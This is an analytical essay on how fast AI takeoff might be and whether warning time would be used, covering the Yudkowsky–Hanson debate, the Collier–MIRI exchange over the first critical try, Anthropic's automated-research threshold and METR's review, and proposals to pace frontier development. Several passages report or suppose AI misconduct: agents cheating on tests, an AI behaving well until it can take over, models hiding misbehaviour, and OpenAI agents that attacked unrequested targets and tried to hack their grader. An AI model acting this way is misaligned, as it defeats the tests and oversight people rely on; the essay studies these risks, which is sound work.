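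So flaws don't have to compound. But an agent that cheats a third of the time is still a bad one, and the newsletter attributes the improvement to a hidden measure of success that the agent couldn't game, so cheating didn't help it. Nobody has a hidden measure of what an AI would do once it was powerful enough to ignore its developers. If a flaw that would appear only at that point helps a model score well earlier, the same process will spread it.

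One of the better reasons to work on control before AI takes over the research is that flaws in early AIs can compound in later ones. If Davidson is right that partial alignment is unstable, a modest improvement in the first AIs that do alignment research could determine whether all later ones become more or less aligned. Later work may have to rely on help from those first AIs.

### Is there a first critical try at any speed?

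Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI able to kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, repeated this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier reviewed the book in *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. She wrote that their argument depends on a fast takeoff, which the book covers in two sentences in its introduction.

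She argues that a single try is hopeless only if earlier systems teach people too little about the dangerous one. If AI improves without big jumps, even fairly quickly, researchers can learn from very similar systems, so they get more than one try. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments didn't depend on fast takeoff.

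A MIRI researcher defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until after it has won. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that a takeover doesn't require an intelligence explosion. They also say that thousands of AIs could take the place of one. *Contra Collier on IABIED* compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, but they get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because a failure would be global, deadly and permanent. Similarly, people may learn something useful from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they gain no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

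Replying in the comments, Collier withdrew the word "foom", saying that it was inaccurate and that she had chosen the most extreme formulation. But she maintained that the book needs a radical discontinuity between the dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the book's story, engineers let an AI called Sable think for sixteen hours. It works out how to change itself during training and ends up thinking in a way its makers can't follow with their tools. She argued that if Sable merely does more of what earlier models did, studying those models should have helped to contain it.

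Another commenter thought Sable was less unusual than Collier suggested. Real training runs often introduce several advances at once, such as access to tools, practice on hard problems and training data written by other AIs. The commenter thought the story was only somewhat more abrupt than the most likely future.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "gradual", which can mean slow or without jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a LessWrong post, warns that people often fail to distinguish discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. The MIRI researcher is right that if AIs ever become able to overpower humanity, there must be a first time, however slowly they get there. Speed changes how much the critical AI differs from the last one that people could safely study. A month between the two, like a month's lead over a rival project, amounts to a difference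 in ability of about 6 per cent if ability doubles every year, but a factor of twenty if it doubles every week.

A difference of 6 per cent would usually be manageable. But an AI that wants power has a reason to behave well until it can win, so a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour. The MIRI researcher mentions this possibility and calls it uncertain. It is the main way slow progress could still end in a single test that nobody had practised for. Researchers can work now on the specific question of whether they can detect such an intention in an AI that can't yet act on it.

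Collier's best point in the exchange is that no particular IQ lets an AI take over the world, because success also depends on who is defending the world and with what. Biologists told her they were very sceptical that an AI could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs surpass human experts but still can't defeat humanity alone. In a gradual takeoff, defenders would have nearly equal AIs of their own while AIs were in that range. If the defenders' AIs are really on their side, the critical try might come much later than Yudkowsky fears, or never.

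By the end, Collier and the MIRI researcher disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Collier agreed that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, and said she was attacking the book's claim that it certainly would. The MIRI researcher agreed that the book doesn't prove certainty, because nobody knows what control research will have achieved by then. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris takes a similar position in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but objects when the book drops that condition. The weaker claim is enough to justify working on better techniques.

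### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind most of these arguments. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. They write that viewing AI as normal "is not to understate its impact", and that both utopians and doomsayers treat AI as a separate species (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

Their forecast depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is the slow process of getting law firms to use it. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. So Narayanan says in his slides presenting *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's transformative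 effects will unfold "over decades".

Reliability is one such limit. In February 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, to announce a paper that measures the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. A bank won't let an agent approve loans just because it usually gets them right. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If so, the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would often favour oversight, since companies bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

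In his 2019 exchange with Dai, Hanson argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that if that trend continued, full automation would be a long way off.

Narayanan and Kapoor still see a need to hurry, but with defences such as computer security that would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they again urge policymakers to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society so that an attack or accident does limited damage. Otherwise, they argue, policymakers will end up resorting to harsher and less effective measures such as nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

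Recent evidence on diffusion is mixed. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their work, received about a billion code contributions in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, about fourteen times the earlier rate. Electricity spread much more slowly. But software is the easiest place for AI to spread, and contributions are a poor measure of value. Anthropic also reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in a few weeks, after which fixing them became the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of human limit, but in this case it holds back defenders more than attackers.

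*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in kind because it may replace human thinking in general, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Labour's share of American income stayed near 60 per cent through more than a century of new technology, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A lasting fall well below that level would be evidence against them, but it might come late. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before it is complete.

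The case for AI as a normal technology is strongest for the next decade or two. It gives good reasons to expect people to keep control while AI is unreliable and organisations are slow to adopt it, but is much less informative about what happens once AI is reliable and most organisations have adopted it.

### What each argument requires

A few arguments for urgency depend on a very fast takeoff but not on a single project becoming dominant. The clearest example comes from Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion would force governments to settle questions such as what rights digital beings have, or who owns resources in space, much faster than human institutions normally can. Governments would have no time for slow trial and error, even if thousands of companies shared the technology. A takeoff lasting decades would remove most of this problem.

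| Reason for urgency | What it requires | What would weaken it most |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions can't decide fast enough | Great speed | A slower takeoff |
| Aligned AI costs more and can't catch up | Competition | Cheap alignment, or customers who insist on it |
| People gradually lose their influence | Competition, and AI that can do most human work | Owners and governments that cooperate |
| Flaws compound between generations | AIs that build AIs, and competition that discourages checking | Tests that an AI can't game |
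| Property rights fail | Superhuman ability | AIs that depend on the same laws as people |
| AIs bend human values | Superhuman ability | Trustworthy AI advisers |
| The first critical try fails | AI able to defeat humanity | Defences that improve as fast as AI |

Dai's argument about a quick handover belongs with the arguments about competition, because AIs' share of wealth grows only if they can keep what they earn and reinvest it faster than people do.

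If foom is impossible, only the argument in the first row fails. The arguments from competition apply before AI is superhuman, and some of the pressures behind them already exist. The deadline, by these arguments, comes when businesses and governments start to depend on AIs they can't easily replace.

The arguments from superhuman ability don't imply when superhuman AI will arrive. Like the argument from foom, they give reason for urgency only if it may arrive before the research is finished. A gradual takeoff, however, could still begin next year.

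## Whether warning time would be used

A gradual takeoff is reassuring only if people use the time it gives them. They would have to see trouble coming, learn from AIs that are too weak to do much harm, and then act. Hanson expected people to do this without much preparation. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said concrete signs of problems would appear before it was too late, and he doubted that people had to coordinate anything big ahead of time. In October 2017, Yudkowsky had argued against relying on such signs.

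### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

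Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everybody sees a room full of calm people. Visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm, which is often false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but none that would let people act without fear of looking foolish.

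One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that even inventors often can't tell how close they are to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran one. Outsiders know less than the leading project, so their estimates should be worse. Yudkowsky hand-picked these cases and doesn't count the inventors who judged their progress correctly.

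He has a better argument from a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One said that no system would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50 and 60 per cent, and a paper submitted within weeks reported about 70. That was still below 80, but the panel's silence suggests that their confidence that AGI was far off didn't come from any model of the next two years.

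A reader replied that forecasting AI could be like rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected number of further rolls is always twenty, even just before the one comes up, so a forecast that stays the same until the end isn't necessarily a mistake. This holds if progress comes in one lump. Hanson expects AI to develop in many small steps, in which case good forecasts should get shorter as people complete the steps.

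People have proposed many milestones as alarms for AGI. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving, and notes that AI passed them without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that such "canaries" will give ample warning. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a critique of his view, points out that this works only if AI reaches the milestones long enough before AGI arrives.

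Yudkowsky predicted that people would stay unsure until very near the end, though the signs might become so obvious that it would be acceptable to say AGI was ten years away. AI company leaders now predict related milestones sooner than that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". So the embarrassment Yudkowsky described about making such predictions has largely gone, at least inside the industry. Either he was too pessimistic about what people would dare to say, or the end is near, and we can't determine which from his argument.

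The same statements are awkward for Hanson. In 2019 he said that people with long experience of AI research were the best source on how close AI was, and that he would be very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience who thought it was almost here. Hassabis has that experience, so by Hanson's own standard at least one of the signs he was waiting for has come.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, even an arbitrary sign could work as an alarm once people had agreed on it and rehearsed what to do. AI companies' safety thresholds are an attempt at something like this.

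### Measuring an acceleration

Benchmarks, the most familiar measure of AI progress, stop working once models solve nearly all the tasks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, the best models went from about 20 per cent to close to full marks in fifteen months, according to Anthropic. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are getting harder to measure. People watching for an acceleration are therefore losing some of their ways to detect it, possibly while it is happening.

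Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, many of which describe how a laboratory works rather than how its models score. The table shows some of them, with one plausible warning for each.

| Measure | Possible warning | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | More of the money goes on computing and less on wages | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
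| Number of researchers | Progress speeds up while the number of staff doesn't | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| Researchers' use of time | People stop doing research and mostly check it | Companies, with time-tracking software |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI helps decide what to train or release | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
| Lists of what AI may do without permission | The lists get longer | Companies |
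| Incidents of AI subversion | AIs get round their instructions or controls more often | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
| Later checks on past reviews | Reviewers turn out to have missed more errors | Companies, with a good deal of effort |

None of these measures is conclusive alone. For example, the share of spending that goes to computing could rise because chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the measures, and would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

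They are most interested in what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, because AIs leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them all day, which human employees wouldn't accept. But automation also produces more work to check. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a day, and reviewers can properly check exactly that many. If AI then raises the number of changes to 8,000 and gives reviewers tools that double their speed, 6,000 changes a day go unchecked.

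Measurements also have to arrive in time. The August risk report covered events up to 15 July, about a month before its publication. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. If the pace of progress has doubled, a one-month delay misses as much progress as a two-month delay used to.

### A warning nobody outside can check

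Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including forecasts for future models, which matter most for advance warning.

METR's assessment resembles a fire alarm, because a body that many people trust has announced that something is happening, and others can act on the announcement without examining the evidence. It seems to have had some of this effect. Mowshowitz was surprised by how many people it surprised, since Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. But the announcement can't persuade anybody who distrusts METR or suspects that Anthropic gains from looking powerful.

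Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That reason is hard to dismiss, because good evidence that AI is accelerating research would often show how the company does it. But if it is enough to justify secrecy, outsiders will see less as the acceleration gets stronger. Brinsa adds that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen in the time between an advance inside the company and its disclosure.

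Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive measures only to auditors or a few government officials. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would still have to take someone's word. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded of the company's hundreds of pages of safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

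### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines in advance what would count as a warning, with a threshold for automated research that Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. AI would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company thinks its newest released model isn't close to that. A doubling in the pace of progress would also meet it, which means achieving in one year what would take two at the baseline rate. The baseline is the fastest extended progress the company has seen without much help from AI.

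The doubling counts only if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of it and if further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the doubling to appear in its data, because the rule applies when the company will "observe or expect" it. This is sensible because a benchmark score measures a finished model, and by then the research that produced it is over.

Anthropic's risk reports assess how close the company is to such dangers. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. It objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR also asked for more leading indicators,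 meaning evidence that changes before the models get better.

METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It changed its mind because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Such evidence is good enough for a weak model, but it would come too late to help with an AI that could do irreparable harm soon after its developers started using it.

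According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from a factor of two than the company itself did.

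METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by that date. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't, so this was a borderline case and not a clear breach that the company had hidden.

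Meanwhile Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, described the threshold to investors. On 26 October it warned them that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

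Anthropic deserves some credit for setting a threshold in advance, letting outsiders examine the evidence and declaring the threshold met without waiting for proof. But it made that decision 118 days after the date by which METR thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed. At twice the old pace, 118 days is enough for nearly eight months' worth of progress. The public also can't check the decision, because the forecasts behind it are secret and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

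It is also unclear what anyone has to do once the threshold is met. The policy contains plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and by AIs, and test models more systematically for misalignment. It also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. After declaring the threshold met, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications", which suggests it hadn't fully decided in advance how to respond.

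### Learning from weaker AIs

Amodei (2026) lends some support to Hanson's advice to wait for real systems, even though he now argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still thinks the 2023 letter in which thousands of people called for a pause in AI development was premature. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or pursue goals coherently, and Ball reports that Amodei compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria.

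Current models have given researchers better material to study. In one real failure, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets at the AI company Hugging Face that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. This is the kind of event people meant by "warning shots", and it helped change the mind of Amodei, who heads a rival company.

AI might also speed up the learning by doing some of the research. When Anthropic's agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a strong one, they closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. If each researcher worked one forty-hour week, the people closed about 0.29 percentage points per hour and the agents, over 800 hours, about 0.12. This comparison favours the people, because the last part of a gap is probably the hardest to close. But the agents' main advantage was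 that a company could buy their time in bulk for about $22 an hour. Hanson has argued that solving problems depends more on total resources than on the number of years, and such cheap researchers would help to support his argument.

However, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because a method that fails on a larger model may fail on the only model where it is urgently needed.

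AI can also check people's work. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Deciding which research is worth doing is harder. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. But in that experiment, the better idea was defined as the one that did better on the benchmark. Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's judgement when Claude has to choose the goals itself.

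AI agents can therefore make rapid progress once a person has turned a safety problem into a score. The same is true of their work on making AI more capable, but there the scores are easier to trust because, for example, it is easy to measure whether a program runs faster. Chan and colleagues suspect that AI will speed up safety research less than capabilities research for this reason, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. A safety method that doesn't work may still get an excellent score, which is less likely to happen with a bad idea for making AI more capable.

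### Pausing and pacing

Employees of frontier AI companies have written an open letter about the pace of AI development. In September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even at that slower pace.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies with access similar to employees'. The most novel is a speed limit, which Amodei calls a control rod for the automation loop. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting it help build the next one.

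Burtsev's model of AI research helps to show the effect of a mandatory 60-day wait. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a development cycle of six months, the extra progress from an improvement takes about ten months to double. The wait lengthens that to about fourteen months. If the cycle has shrunk to a week, the doubling time is twelve days without the wait and nearly four months with it. The rule would therefore slow foom far more than a gradual takeoff, provided that everyone obeyed it and the feedback loop ran through new models.

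Warning time may not be used. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. In a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. A different takeoff model would give a different number, but research would still continue during the wait.

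Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day version, which gains 37 days in the same simulation. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) reports that the company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day rule covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so it seems to leave the new model free to work on safety in the meantime, which may be worth more than the delay.

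Critics who want a full stop find this almost insulting. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he took Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says 85 would have been more accurate.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects from the other side, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage. His suspicion is reasonable for audits and risk assessments, which cost a large company relatively little but might ruin a small one. It is less convincing for the waiting period, because a rule that stops a company from using its strongest new model hurts the leading companies most and gives the others time to catch up.

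That is also the main practical objection to the rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it lets AI improve AI, and that most pacing has to apply to the whole industry. A month later Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait alone, so it can evidently accept a short delay. How long a delay a country can accept depends on its lead. If American companies are several months ahead of Chinese ones, they could lose four months and perhaps still be ahead.

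Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than any American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. They disagree less about China than about how long the safety work will take, and neither has good data on that.

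Any agreement would also need verification. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether the model inside is serving customers or designing its successor. Inspectors would need the kind of internal information that Chan and colleagues want companies to collect, such as how a company divides its computing power and what it permits its AIs to do. Anthropic's redactions show that a company can be reluctant to publish this information even after volunteering for an inspection.

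Companies that say they want limits don't yet agree on what to measure. At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

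### Speed as a decision

All these proposals depend on people being able to choose the speed of takeoff. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky were mainly trying to forecast it. They argued about the returns to self-improvement and how easily discoveries leak, and neither gave much attention to the possibility that the leading developers would see an explosion coming and slow it down. Hardly anybody would have had time to try in Yudkowsky's scenario, and in Hanson's, rivals would restrain one another without anyone having to control the speed.

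Vinge had already considered this idea in 1993 and rejected it, because he thought automation gave such an advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. His objection, which is about the companies and countries that would have to obey the rule, applies to Amodei's rod. So does Yudkowsky's 2013 point that an intelligent system, unlike uranium, looks for a way round obstacles.

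Hanson infers from the low probability of foom that early work has little value, but this needs a qualification if people can influence the speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foom has a 2 per cent chance if somebody monitors automated research and can slow it, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. A sceptic might correctly put the probability at 2 per cent and conclude that monitoring is a waste of money, even though the probability would be higher without it. The break-even comparison between working now and waiting has the same weakness, since it treats the probability of foom as fixed. The qualification matters most for work on measurement, inspection and ways to stop a training run. It matters much less for the theoretical research that Yudkowsky thought most urgent, which would make a foom safer but no less likely.
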